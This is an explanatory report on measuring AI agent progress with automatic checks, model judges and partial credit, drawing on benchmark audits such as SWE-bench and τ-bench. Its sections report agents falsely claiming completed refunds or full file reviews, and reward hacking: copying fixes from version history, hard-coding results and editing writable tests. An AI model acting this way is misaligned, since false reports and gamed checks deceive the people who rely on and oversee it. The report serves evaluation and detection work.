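# Measuring the progress of AI agents with automatic checks and model judges

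## What counts as progress, and what can be observed

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's booking system. Businesses use agents to write and repair code, answer customers, operate office software and gather material for reports. Measuring an agent is harder than marking an exam paper because it may take hundreds of steps and leave behind changed files, new database rows and sent messages as well as a final answer. A program can check some of this, for instance by running tests. Judging the quality of the rest requires a person or, often now, another language model.

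### Tasks, runs and outcomes

A task is a piece of work with defined inputs and a standard of success. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The transcript is the full record of a run, including the messages, tool calls and tool results. The outcome is the state of files, databases or documents when the run ends. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, draws the same distinctions but calls a run a "trial". Other sources call it an "episode" or "rollout". The terms are still unsettled, so the US standards agency NIST used *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* to ask the public which ones the field should standardise.

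An agent's score always measures the model and its harness together. The harness (also "scaffold") is the software that passes the model its instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. NAAIMES (2026), a network of official evaluators from several countries, lists scaffolding among the things that set agent evaluations apart from simpler ones, along with the agent's reliability and the set-up of the closed environment it works in.

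Verdicts come from three sources. An automatic check is a program that uses the outcome or the transcript to decide whether a stated condition holds, such as whether a reservation exists or whether the test command ended with exit code 0, the conventional signal of success. A model judge is a language model that gives a verdict or score on an output, often against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A human grader reads the output and judges it in the same way. Automatic checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, but Anthropic warns that they easily reject valid work in an unexpected form. Model judges can grade free-form work, but their verdicts vary from one reading to the next and need to be calibrated against human judgments. Expert human graders provide the reference standard and cost the most.

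### The agent's statement and the outcome

Anthropic defines the outcome using the example of an agent that ends a conversation by telling the customer that the flight is booked. The outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. If it doesn't, the run has failed, even though the agent reported success.

Agents often claim success on tasks they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 transcripts from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which a program compares the final state with the required one. In one transcript, an airline agent reported refunding $686 to the customer's card, but the database had no record of it. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching their closing messages for phrases that claim success or admit failure, a method that agreed with a human reader on 91.5% of a sample of 200.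 Agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 48% of the failed retail runs. These false claims occurred in about 6% of all runs. In telecom, agents claimed success in only 3% of failed runs. The simulated customer in those tasks can inspect the state independently, which may discourage false claims, but Advani offers this only as a hypothesis because the study had a single domain of that type, with 15 cases.

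A transcript can show that an agent's statement is false even when there is no database to check it against. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and used the tool calls to determine which files each agent had opened. The test was lenient, since one line unique to a file was enough to count it as opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

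Agents can also complete a task and fail to report it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studies embodied agents, which move around and handle objects, and must report when they have finished. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the required state in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them. It usually kept navigating instead.

### Three meanings of progress

Progress can mean that an agent gets closer to completing its task within a single run. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails at the start, and Anthropic recommends giving it partial credit. Evaluations usually do this with checkpoints, which are intermediate conditions that each earn part of the score.

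Progress may instead mean that runs succeed more often. Measuring this takes many runs, because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes 30 runs of GPT-4o, by now an old model, on one task of removing duplicate records. Fourteen runs got a perfect score and sixteen got zero. No run scored near the average of 0.47, which could wrongly suggest an agent that tends to get halfway. Even 30 runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 64%.

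A success rate also means different things to different users. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all of them do (pass^k) is *p*^*k*. With *p* at 75% and three runs, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%. Pass@k matters more to a programmer who can throw away bad attempts, while pass^k matters more to a company whose agent talks to every customer once.

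Or they may mean that a new model does better than the last. A fair comparison holds the tasks, the harness and the standard fixed, but which model does better can still depend on the mix of tasks. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave 27 models the same 191 tasks in one harness. Claude Haiku 5.5 beat the larger Sonnet 5.5 on routine tasks, 77.7% to 66.9%. On strategy tasks, where the agent has to work out an unstated rule or build and test a solution, Sonnet led 41.9% to 25.6%.

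Progress can also go unnoticed if the results stay below the pass mark. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* observes that if every generation of models produces research ideas just below the acceptable level, users will feel that nothing has changed, although each generation came closer. A test can also lack problems hard enough to measure the strongest models. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the test suite of METR, an independent evaluator, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on the model's ability.

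### Why activity is a poor measure

Steps taken, tool calls made and tokens used (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) are easy to count during a run, but higher counts don't necessarily mean more progress. For every one of the 27 models that Liu and colleagues tested, failed runs averaged more tool calls than successful ones. One model, Kimi-K3, used 77% of its tokens on the 31% of tasks that it failed.

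Part of the reason may be that hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which also found a loose association between token use and failure, gives this caution. The caution matters more for explaining the association than for practice, because someone watching an agent make its sixtieth tool call still cannot tell whether it is getting closer to the answer or is lost.

Comparing agents on identical tasks avoids this difficulty. On 105 tasks that both models solved, Liu and colleagues counted an average of 16 calls for Gemini-4-Argon and 36 for Gemini-3.8-Flash. To see what the extra calls accomplished, they had people map the facts and intermediate results that a solution to each task might need. They credited a call if it found something new on the map or prepared for a later call that did. On one task, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both answered correctly,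 and each took two steps that found new evidence, but GPT-6.1 Sol took three steps in total and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took fifteen. Some of the uncredited work may have been sensible checking, since no map covers every useful detour. These figures are therefore better for comparing agents than for judging whether a particular call was wasted.

More effort can improve an agent's results, but the token count alone doesn't show by how much. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 used about 50% more tokens than Opus 4.7 and gained only roughly two points.

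An agent can take many correct steps and still fail the task. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) examined 473 failed runs on τ²-bench. In 67% of them the agent had made more than half of the required tool calls correctly, but only 6% ended with the database in the right state. Typically the agent handled the routine operations and then missed one action at a decision point. *EgoBench* (2026) notes that an agent can also raise a score based on required calls by making many other calls along with them. It therefore has a stricter score that also requires the right final database state.

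### From checkable to open-ended tasks

Tasks differ in how much of the outcome a program can check. A program can check the answer to a competition mathematics problem if that answer is a single number. For a refund to an annoyed customer, a program can confirm that the refund went through, but the tone of the conversation needs a judge. A market research report is harder for a program to check. The program can compare a quoted revenue figure with the true one, but experts may disagree about whether the report is comprehensive. A short story written from a prompt is the hardest of these to check. It is an open-ended task, which means that many results are acceptable and no program can fully decide their quality.

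Researchers often divide this range into two categories for convenience. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) classes story writing as "open-ended" and code generation and business spreadsheets as "verifiable". *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects that "hard to verify" is a leftover category, about as informative as sorting birds into ravens and everything else. A commenter on that essay expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the rest. Preparation can also move a task along the range. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of asking for the name of a Dutch footballer. A list of famous ones makes answers easier to check, though many would still take some work to verify.

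How far a score generalises depends on the kind of task. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt tentatively estimated that by March 2026 agents could succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided that the result was easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. Easy checking may not be the reason agents do well on such tasks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several explanations based on measurable properties of tasks and found little support for any, which it attributes mainly to the limits of the data. Still, most benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks that are easy to verify, and a high score on them is weak evidence about work that is poorly defined and hard to verify.

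Many real jobs contain both sorts of work. In an invented example, a small firm has an invoicing program that charges 20% tax. The rate rises to 21% on 1 July, but invoices dated earlier, and any refunds against them, keep the old rate. An agent must update the program and write a one-page note explaining the change to customers. The firm has 40 tests for the program and a database of 200 sample invoices, and a script can recompute the tax on each invoice. A script can also count the note's pages and look for the date, but a judge must assess whether a customer with no interest in tax would understand the note and know what to do next.

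### False passes and false fails

A false pass is a verdict of success on work that fails the true standard. A program might pass all 40 tests but pay back too much tax on a July refund of a June invoice, because no test covers that case. A false fail is a verdict of failure on work that meets the standard. For example, a script that searches the note for "21%" would reject one that says "21 per cent". Judges and human graders also make both errors, such as approving a fluent note that gives the wrong date.

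Published benchmarks contain both false passes and false fails. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the checks behind 267 agent tasks and discarded 45 tasks for confirmed defects. Thirty-five of these shared one fault that could produce false passes: the code that read the test results of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, counted skipped tests as passed. Anthropic reports a case of false fails, in which Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grading rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs the score was 95%, but the repairs included clearer tasks and a less restrictive harness, so false fails do not account for the whole gap. Such faults rarely show in the score, so evaluators find them by reading transcripts. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends AI tools to help review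 large numbers of them.

A low rate of false passes or false rejections means little without the other rate, since a check that rejects everything never produces a false pass. When Yin and colleagues had 19 models write checks, the checks rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones.

Both definitions also depend on a "true standard", which somebody has to choose. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it for the customer's benefit, and the check marked the run as failed. Anthropic considers the agent's solution better for the user than the expected one, so the verdict is a false fail by the customer's standard, though it might not be by the airline's.

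## Writing a check that a program can run

An automatic check can test only what someone has stated precisely, so writing one starts with the task description. Anthropic's rule is that two experts in the field, working independently, should agree on whether a result passes. If they wouldn't, the evaluator should rewrite the task before writing any code to grade it.

### Splitting the task into conditions

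"Update the invoicing program for the new tax rate" breaks this rule because two accountants could disagree about which rate applies when a customer returns goods in July that were invoiced in June. The fuller version of the task settles this case. It also settles the case of an invoice dated 30 June but sent on 2 July, because the rate depends on the date on the invoice. The evaluator can then list the conditions and find a way to check whether each one is met.

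| Condition | What can decide it |
|---|---|
| Invoices dated 1 July or later carry 21% tax | New tests, and a script that recomputes the tax |
| Earlier invoices, and refunds against them, stay at 20% | New tests, and the same script |
| The rest of the program works as before | The firm's 40 existing tests |
| The agent has not altered the 200 sample invoices | A comparison of the database before and after |
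| The note fits on one page and gives the date and the new rate | A script that reads the document |
| A customer with no interest in tax would understand the note | A model judge or a person |

The description must also contain everything that the check relies on. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. In some METR tasks, agents were instructed to reach a stated score but got credit only for exceeding it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it.

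People who know the intended answer easily overlook gaps between a prompt and its tests. The instructions for auditors in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) suggest imagining five competent developers working from the prompt without seeing the tests. If the prompt has several reasonable readings and the tests accept only one, the task is flawed, even when the reference solution makes the intended reading obvious.

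### What each signal proves

The simplest signal is the exit code of a test command. pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven codes for pytest, a program that runs tests written in Python. Code 0 means that every collected test passed, 1 that some failed, and 5 that pytest found no tests. The others stand for an interrupted run, an internal error, a usage error and too many warnings. A check that fails the agent only on code 1 would pass a run in which pytest found no tests. A check that fails the agent on every code except 0 can fail it because the evaluator mistyped a folder name. It is safer to record codes 2 to 5 as "no verdict" and find out what happened. Code 0 also doesn't show how many tests ran. If an agent deletes 39 of 40 tests and the last one passes, pytest still returns 0, so the evaluator should run a separate copy of the tests and count them.

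Shell pipelines can cause a less visible error, in which a check records a pass even though tests failed. A pipeline passes the output of one command to the next, as in `pytest | tee results.txt`, where `tee` shows the test results on the screen and saves them to a file. According to GNU's *Pipelines*, a page of the Bash manual, a pipeline's exit status is by default that of its last command. If 12 of the 40 tests fail but `tee` saves the file successfully, the pipeline returns 0 and the check records a pass. With `set -o pipefail`, the pipeline instead returns the status of the last command that failed, or 0 if none did.

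Individual tests give more information than the code that sums them up. *SWE-bench*, the best-known benchmark of this kind, takes its tests from real software projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 open-source Python projects. They selected changes that resolved a reported issue and came with tests, then ran those tests before and after the human fix. A task qualified only if at least one test went from failing to passing, and 2,294 tasks remained after all the filters. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It solves the task only if the fail-to-pass tests now pass and the tests of existing functions (a median of 51 per task) also pass.

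A fail-to-pass test shows that the agent changed the behaviour in question, and an agent that does nothing can't pass it. A test that must keep passing shows only that the agent hasn't broken the particular function it checks. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers modified along with their fix, so damage elsewhere in the project can go unnoticed.

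For the invoicing program, a new test might create an invoice dated 3 July and check for 21%. It fails on the old program and should pass on the new one. One of the 40 existing tests may create an August invoice and check for 20%, so a correct update would make it fail. The evaluator should run all 40 on a program known to be correct and keep only those that still pass.

When the task is to change records, the check can compare databases. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, scores a run as *r* = *r*_action × *r*_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome. The second is 1 if the agent's replies contain all the required information. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much money two options would save. The agent passes if the only change to the database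 is the return of that bottle, with the refund going to the right credit card, and if "54.04" and "41.64" appear in its messages. Yao and colleagues concede that passing may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent that issued the return without asking the customer to confirm would violate the shop's policy but leave the same database.

Comparing whole databases works only if the task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the simulated customers' instructions until they saw no ambiguity left, running each retail task more than 40 times and inspecting those with low success rates. AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments, does not require a single correct outcome. According to *ProST* (2025), its check tests the final database against several statements written by hand. More than one outcome can therefore pass,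 but the check can miss damage that none of the statements cover. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) says that a check should accept every end state a successful agent could reach, and should also look at parts of the state that the task gave the agent no reason to touch.

Evidence of what an agent did to a database has to come from the database itself. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that MedAgentBench, a benchmark built around clinical records, tells the agent that its request to write a record "executed successfully", although no code performs the write. The grader then scores the message the agent sent. The scoring program in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) instead reads the database before and after each run and never counts the agent's account as evidence.

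Required tool calls are the weakest of these signals, since a call proves only that the agent asked for something. Anthropic also advises against requiring a fixed sequence of calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers didn't anticipate. Calls are still useful for checking steps that leave no trace in the final state, such as verifying a customer's identity before a refund. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system in which a model writes the checks, takes a sensible approach. Its checks compare states wherever that can settle a requirement, and use the transcript only for what the state can't show. In practice, evaluators often omit the transcript checks. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that τ-bench can also check actions and messages, but that most tasks leave these checks out of the main score.

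### Testing the check

A check is a program and can have bugs, so the evaluator needs to test it on solutions they already know are correct or incorrect.

The first is a reference solution, which must pass. A pass shows that the task is solvable and that the check accepts at least one right answer. The second is an agent that does nothing, which must fail. In the invoicing example, the unmodified program passes all 40 existing tests, so a check made up of those tests alone would give full marks for no work. The third is a valid but unusual solution, which must pass. An agent might store the tax rates in a small table of dates instead of adding a condition to the code, or write "21 per cent" in the note. Zhang and colleagues add near-misses, which are almost right but must fail. Here, one would apply the new rate from 2 July, and another would use 21% for refunds of June invoices.

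An agent can score well by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench are impossible by design, for example because the customer wants to change a ticket that can't be changed under the rules. The agent should refuse, and the check passes if the database hasn't changed. An agent that returns empty responses passes every one of these tasks, and its score of 38% beat the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o.

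τ²-bench, the successor to the original benchmark, still has this problem. Zhang and colleagues generated test solutions for 146 of its airline and banking tasks by removing or altering steps in the reference solution. The official check judged every test solution correctly on 89 tasks. On 33 others, it rejected the do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near-miss, and it caught only 53% of near-misses on average. On the remaining 24, the do-nothing agent passed the database comparison, and it got full marks on 23 of them because they had no other requirement. The check never rejected a valid variation, so all its errors favoured the agent.

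Zhang and colleagues also test a check by deleting one of its conditions and seeing whether any of their test solutions exposes the deletion. If none does, the solutions aren't testing that condition. The researchers also ran everything three times and dropped two of 140 SWE-bench tasks because the verdicts changed between runs. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* describes injecting known damage into each type of database before the experiment to confirm that the scoring program would detect it.

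A reference solution can itself be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which has coding agents revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own checks, including 24 false fails and 2 false passes. Some of the expected answers came from the reference program, so running that program through the check could not reveal errors in those answers. One such error was found when three models independently produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference, which used a scale factor that the specification had never defined. Such agreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong. In another case, four solutions agreed on a number and the reference was right, because the program that generated the answers repaired a faulty polygon before measuring its area and the grading program did not.

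These tests matter even more when a model writes the check, because such checks often reject valid work. Yin and colleagues found this problem, and Zhang and colleagues' system had it too. On Terminal-Bench, the system rejected the do-nothing agent on 97% of tasks but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Even a check that passes every test may still misjudge solutions its author didn't think of.

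### What audits of published checks found

Published benchmarks have had more scrutiny than most private ones, and auditors keep finding faulty checks in them. Whether the faulty checks seem mainly too lenient or too strict depends partly on where the auditors look.

Zhang and colleagues searched for faulty checks mostly by damaging correct solutions, which is a good way to find false passes. For DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written checks, they removed one block of changes at a time from the correct patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks, even though they considered DeepSWE's checks the strongest official ones they examined. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the checks for 6 of the 33 tasks they could test accepted an output with a deliberate error that violated the task's requirements. For Agents' Last Exam, a set of difficult professional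 tasks, a model read the checks' code and proposed faults, which the team then tried to confirm by running actual solutions. They succeeded for 27 of 82 tasks. One check for a data-processing task compared five totals but did not verify which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

A check can also pass incorrect work if it tests too narrow a range of inputs. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and the benchmark tests those programs on random numbers. Zhu and colleagues found that the tests varied the numbers but never the shape of the data or its layout in memory. They estimate that this inflated the rate of programs judged correct by 31 percentage points. Checks can also fail correct work when they become outdated. In the section of OSWorld that uses the Chrome browser,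 13 of 46 tasks had broken because websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which made one agent's score on that section 28 points too low.

The most consequential audit examined SWE-bench. OpenAI had already tried to repair the benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that the reviewers flagged 61.1% of these tasks because their tests could reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified, which developers then used to announce progress in coding. By early 2026 improvement had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

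OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. The first is faulty tests. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description left open. For example, one fix to the code-checking tool Pylint introduced a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The description never mentions this function, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails before any test has run. In another 18.8%, the tests required functionality that the description didn't mention. One task describes a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

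The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. False fails are most common among such tasks. The roughly 82 faulty tasks make up at least 16% or so of the benchmark's 500, and the share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the rest. Since the best models fail only 19% of tasks, many of their remaining failures may be on tasks that no honest solution can pass.

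OpenAI's second reason is that models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows it recalling the parameter from the release notes of the web framework Django. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this adds to a score. The two faults also make each other worse, because when a test requires an unstated name, a model that solves the problem still fails unless it remembers the name.

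OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place. It retracted that recommendation less than five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks. Software engineers, five to each task, found 249. They found tests that were too strict, prompts that omitted requirements, misleading prompts, and tests so loose that incomplete work could pass.

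The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so if 200 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Loose tests would explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memorized solutions may explain others. A high score therefore doesn't show that a benchmark's tasks are sound.

### Reward hacking and how transcripts expose it

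Reward hacking means satisfying the check without doing the task as intended, whether or not the agent meant to cheat. One common form is looking up the answer, in a file the evaluator left behind or on the internet. Another is special-casing, where the agent writes code that returns the expected result for the tested inputs and does nothing useful for others. An agent may also be able to alter the tests. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, gave agents write access to its test files, so an agent could score 100% without completing any job. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit with the same result on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, where the tests ran in an environment the agent could modify.

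Careful preparation removes some of the ways an agent can pass without solving the task. The tests should run in a clean environment that the agent has never touched, and the agent shouldn't have access to the answers. Answers are easy to leave exposed in software projects because the version history may contain the human fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research group, in its own runs, blocks network access and deletes all history later than the reported issue. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Anthropic had a similar problem with internal tests in which Claude read the history left by earlier runs.

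A copied solution passes the tests as well as an original one, so the score doesn't show any of this, but the transcript usually does, because it records the agent opening the history or searching for the benchmark by name. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, is the largest study of this kind among these sources. It covers 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, which cost about $40,000. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the kinds of fault found in the logs are still relevant.

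Kapoor and colleagues had 21,730 transcripts, too many to read by hand, so they used Docent, a tool in which language models search transcripts for behaviour that fits a written description. Their main analysis covers 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. On AssistantBench, which asks questions that require searching the web, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the correct answer in a published copy of the benchmark or in a paper. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, both made up of scientific computing tasks, agents sometimes hard-coded plausible results to pass the tests. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand, which shows how often the tool raised a false alarm but not how many cases it missed, so these counts are best read as minimums.

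The transcripts also showed differences between failures that receive the same score. An agent that leaks a customer's credit card details while failing gets zero, the same as one that gives no answer. In some customer service runs, agents booked flights with the wrong card. A company deciding whether to use an agent would want to know how the agent tends to fail.

Evaluators caused some of the faults. The official code for τ-bench includes an agent that receives worked examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues found in the logs that these examples included tasks from the benchmark itself, but they had already paid for the runs and had to discard them. On the three benchmarks in the main analysis, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Not every obstacle caused the failure, but obstacles were common enough that it is risky to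 treat the failure rate as a measure of ability.

Reading a failed run therefore means deciding whether the agent or the task caused the failure. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* attributes the failure to the agent if the prompt states a requirement clearly and the agent misreads or forgets it, and to the task if the agent would have had to guess what the tests required. An incomplete solution doesn't automatically count against the agent, since the prompt may never have asked for the missing part. Anthropic adds a warning sign that doesn't require reading the runs. When a strong model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is more often broken than too hard.

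Successful runs deserve the same attention, though people have less reason to question them. Suppose the updated invoicing program gets the tax right on all 200 sample invoices. The transcript might show that the agent opened the samples, worked out each answer and stored the results in a lookup table. The program would then fail on the first real invoice in July. The evaluator can catch this by holding back a second set of invoices with other dates and amounts, and running the program on them after the agent has finished.

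## Giving partial credit on long tasks

Pass-or-fail scoring loses more information as tasks get longer, because a long task has more parts and an agent fails if it misses any one of them. The desktop tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* would take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them but scored 54.8% when given credit for the parts it got right.

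The two scores can also rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% to 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% to 18.2%). Four models compared in the paper completed none of the 17 longest tasks, so a pass rate can't distinguish between them there. The paper also concludes that extra computation raises partial credit rather than completion, but some of its figures suggest otherwise. Opus 4.8 wrote about six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5, and its partial score was five points higher and its completion rate nearly eight points higher.

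### Building the checkpoints

The evaluator should derive the checkpoints from the task before looking at any run. Otherwise, the checkpoints may describe how one agent happened to work. The invoicing task might have ten checkpoints. Six concern the note to customers: it exists, fits on one page, gives the date, gives the new rate, explains that earlier invoices keep the old rate, and makes sense to someone with no interest in tax. Three concern invoices dated 1 July or later: one-off invoices carry 21%, recurring invoices carry 21%, and the printed copy shows the new rate. The tenth is that a refund uses the rate on the original invoice, whether 20% or 21%.

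The list leaves out the 40 existing tests and the 200 sample invoices because an agent that did nothing would get credit for them. It is better to treat them as conditions that a run can only break.

Checkpoints should test the final state, regardless of the order in which the agent did the steps. An agent then loses no credit for writing the note before working on the program, or for making a mistake early and correcting it later. *OSWorld 2.0* uses this approach to allow for different valid routes.

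Sometimes how an agent reaches a result matters too, for instance in medicine or law. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checklist of the steps an agent should take in such cases. The items are also kept as independent as possible, so that an agent that opens the wrong web page can still earn points later. But the checklist measures compliance with the steps rather than progress towards the result. On a question about Formula 1 results, GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for compliance and got the answer wrong, while GPT-4.1 scored 84 and got it right. The study is small, with 20 tasks and 133 checklist questions.

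In the same example, GPT-4.1 missed one of twelve steps because it added up the drivers' points itself instead of running code. It would have scored 92 with equal weights, but it scored 84 because Gritta and colleagues had given that step a high weight. They recommend weighting steps by risk, which suits a compliance score, but measuring how much work is finished requires different weights.

### How OSWorld 2.0 scores a task

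*OSWorld 2.0* has an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. Two people complete each task and confirm that the checkpoints cover the main work with balanced weights. In one task, the agent must claim the costs of a conference trip by reading the reimbursement policy, finding receipts in an email inbox, comparing them with bank records, copying an employee number from an old report, and submitting the claim with attachments. One agent took 493 steps and submitted a claim that scored 0.76. It had entered the wrong location for the daily allowance and left out a few images.

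In another task, an agent had to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. It scored 0.35. The holes and overall dimensions were largely correct, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter. These scores measure how much of the result is right, not how useful it is. A finance department might correct the claim in minutes, but a workshop probably couldn't use the bracket at all.

Programs determine most of the score. Model judges account for 11.53% of the total and at most half of the score on any one task. They answer yes-or-no questions that a program can't check, such as whether an edited image meets a visual requirement. To test the judges, the researchers took three states from each of 20 tasks and compared four models' verdicts with human ones. Agreement ranged from 93.0% to 98.5%, and the benchmark uses the model with the highest agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

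Because this share is so small, judging errors can have little effect on the average partial score. They matter more for the completion rate, since an agent must meet every checkpoint to complete a task, and a single wrong verdict can turn a completed task into a failed one.

Checkpoints can also be faulty. In one example from the paper, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but the program checks only the places along the way, so a driving route would earn credit. Faulty checks can also wrongly take away points. An agent applying for a visa document noticed that the applicant's bank certificate was $6,000 short, asked for a new one and submitted the application, but it lost points because of a fault in how the scoring program compared equivalent values.

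### Tying each item to the transcript

Many older benchmarks have only a final pass-or-fail check and saved transcripts. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) adds partial credit to such benchmarks retroactively. People write the rules for a good checklist item once. A model then follows those rules to write a checklist for each task from its instructions and official check, without seeing any run. Every item must quote the instructions word for word, and a program confirms that the quotation appears there. This produced 713 items for 87 tasks.

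A second model reads a transcript and answers "yes", "no" or "abstain" for each item. Only tool results and file contents count as evidence, not the agent's own statements. "Abstain" means that the transcript doesn't contain enough evidence to decide. The score is

score = yes / (yes + no).

Abstentions therefore don't raise or lower a score, but they can make it misleading. A run with one "yes" and seven abstentions scores 100%, so Qin and colleagues also report coverage, the share of items the judge could decide, which would be one in eight here.

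Evaluators can then add the official result as one more item, so that a failed run doesn't get full marks. In one run, the transcript supported all nine items, but the official check rejected the saved file. Adding the official result changed the score from 9/9 to 9/10.

Asking about separate checklist items worked somewhat better than asking the same model for one overall score. In 96 runs from 12 tasks, checklist scores matched people's preferences between two runs 73.0% of the time, against 61.3% for overall scores. The probability that a random passing run outscored a random failing one was also higher with the checklist, at 0.689 against 0.619, where 0.5 is chance. However, on runs scored by both methods, the 95% confidence interval for the difference just includes zero.

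The checklist also shows differences that pass-or-fail grading misses. Qin and colleagues compared runs with and without a "skill", a package of written instructions for a kind of task. In 879 pairs, both runs failed. The run with the skill scored more than 0.10 higher in 20.9% of these pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%. Ordinary variation between runs could produce much of this nearly even split, so the figures don't show that the skills caused the differences.

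The method depends on what the transcript contains. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge abstained on 42.1% of items, and in 58 of 74 pairs the successful and unsuccessful runs got the same score. In one pair, both runs met all three items taken from the issue description, and only the official tests showed that one fix didn't work. Human readers had similar difficulty on the original tasks. Working from transcripts alone, they gave passing runs an average of 8.86 out of 10 for progress and failing runs 7.88.

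### Following progress during a run

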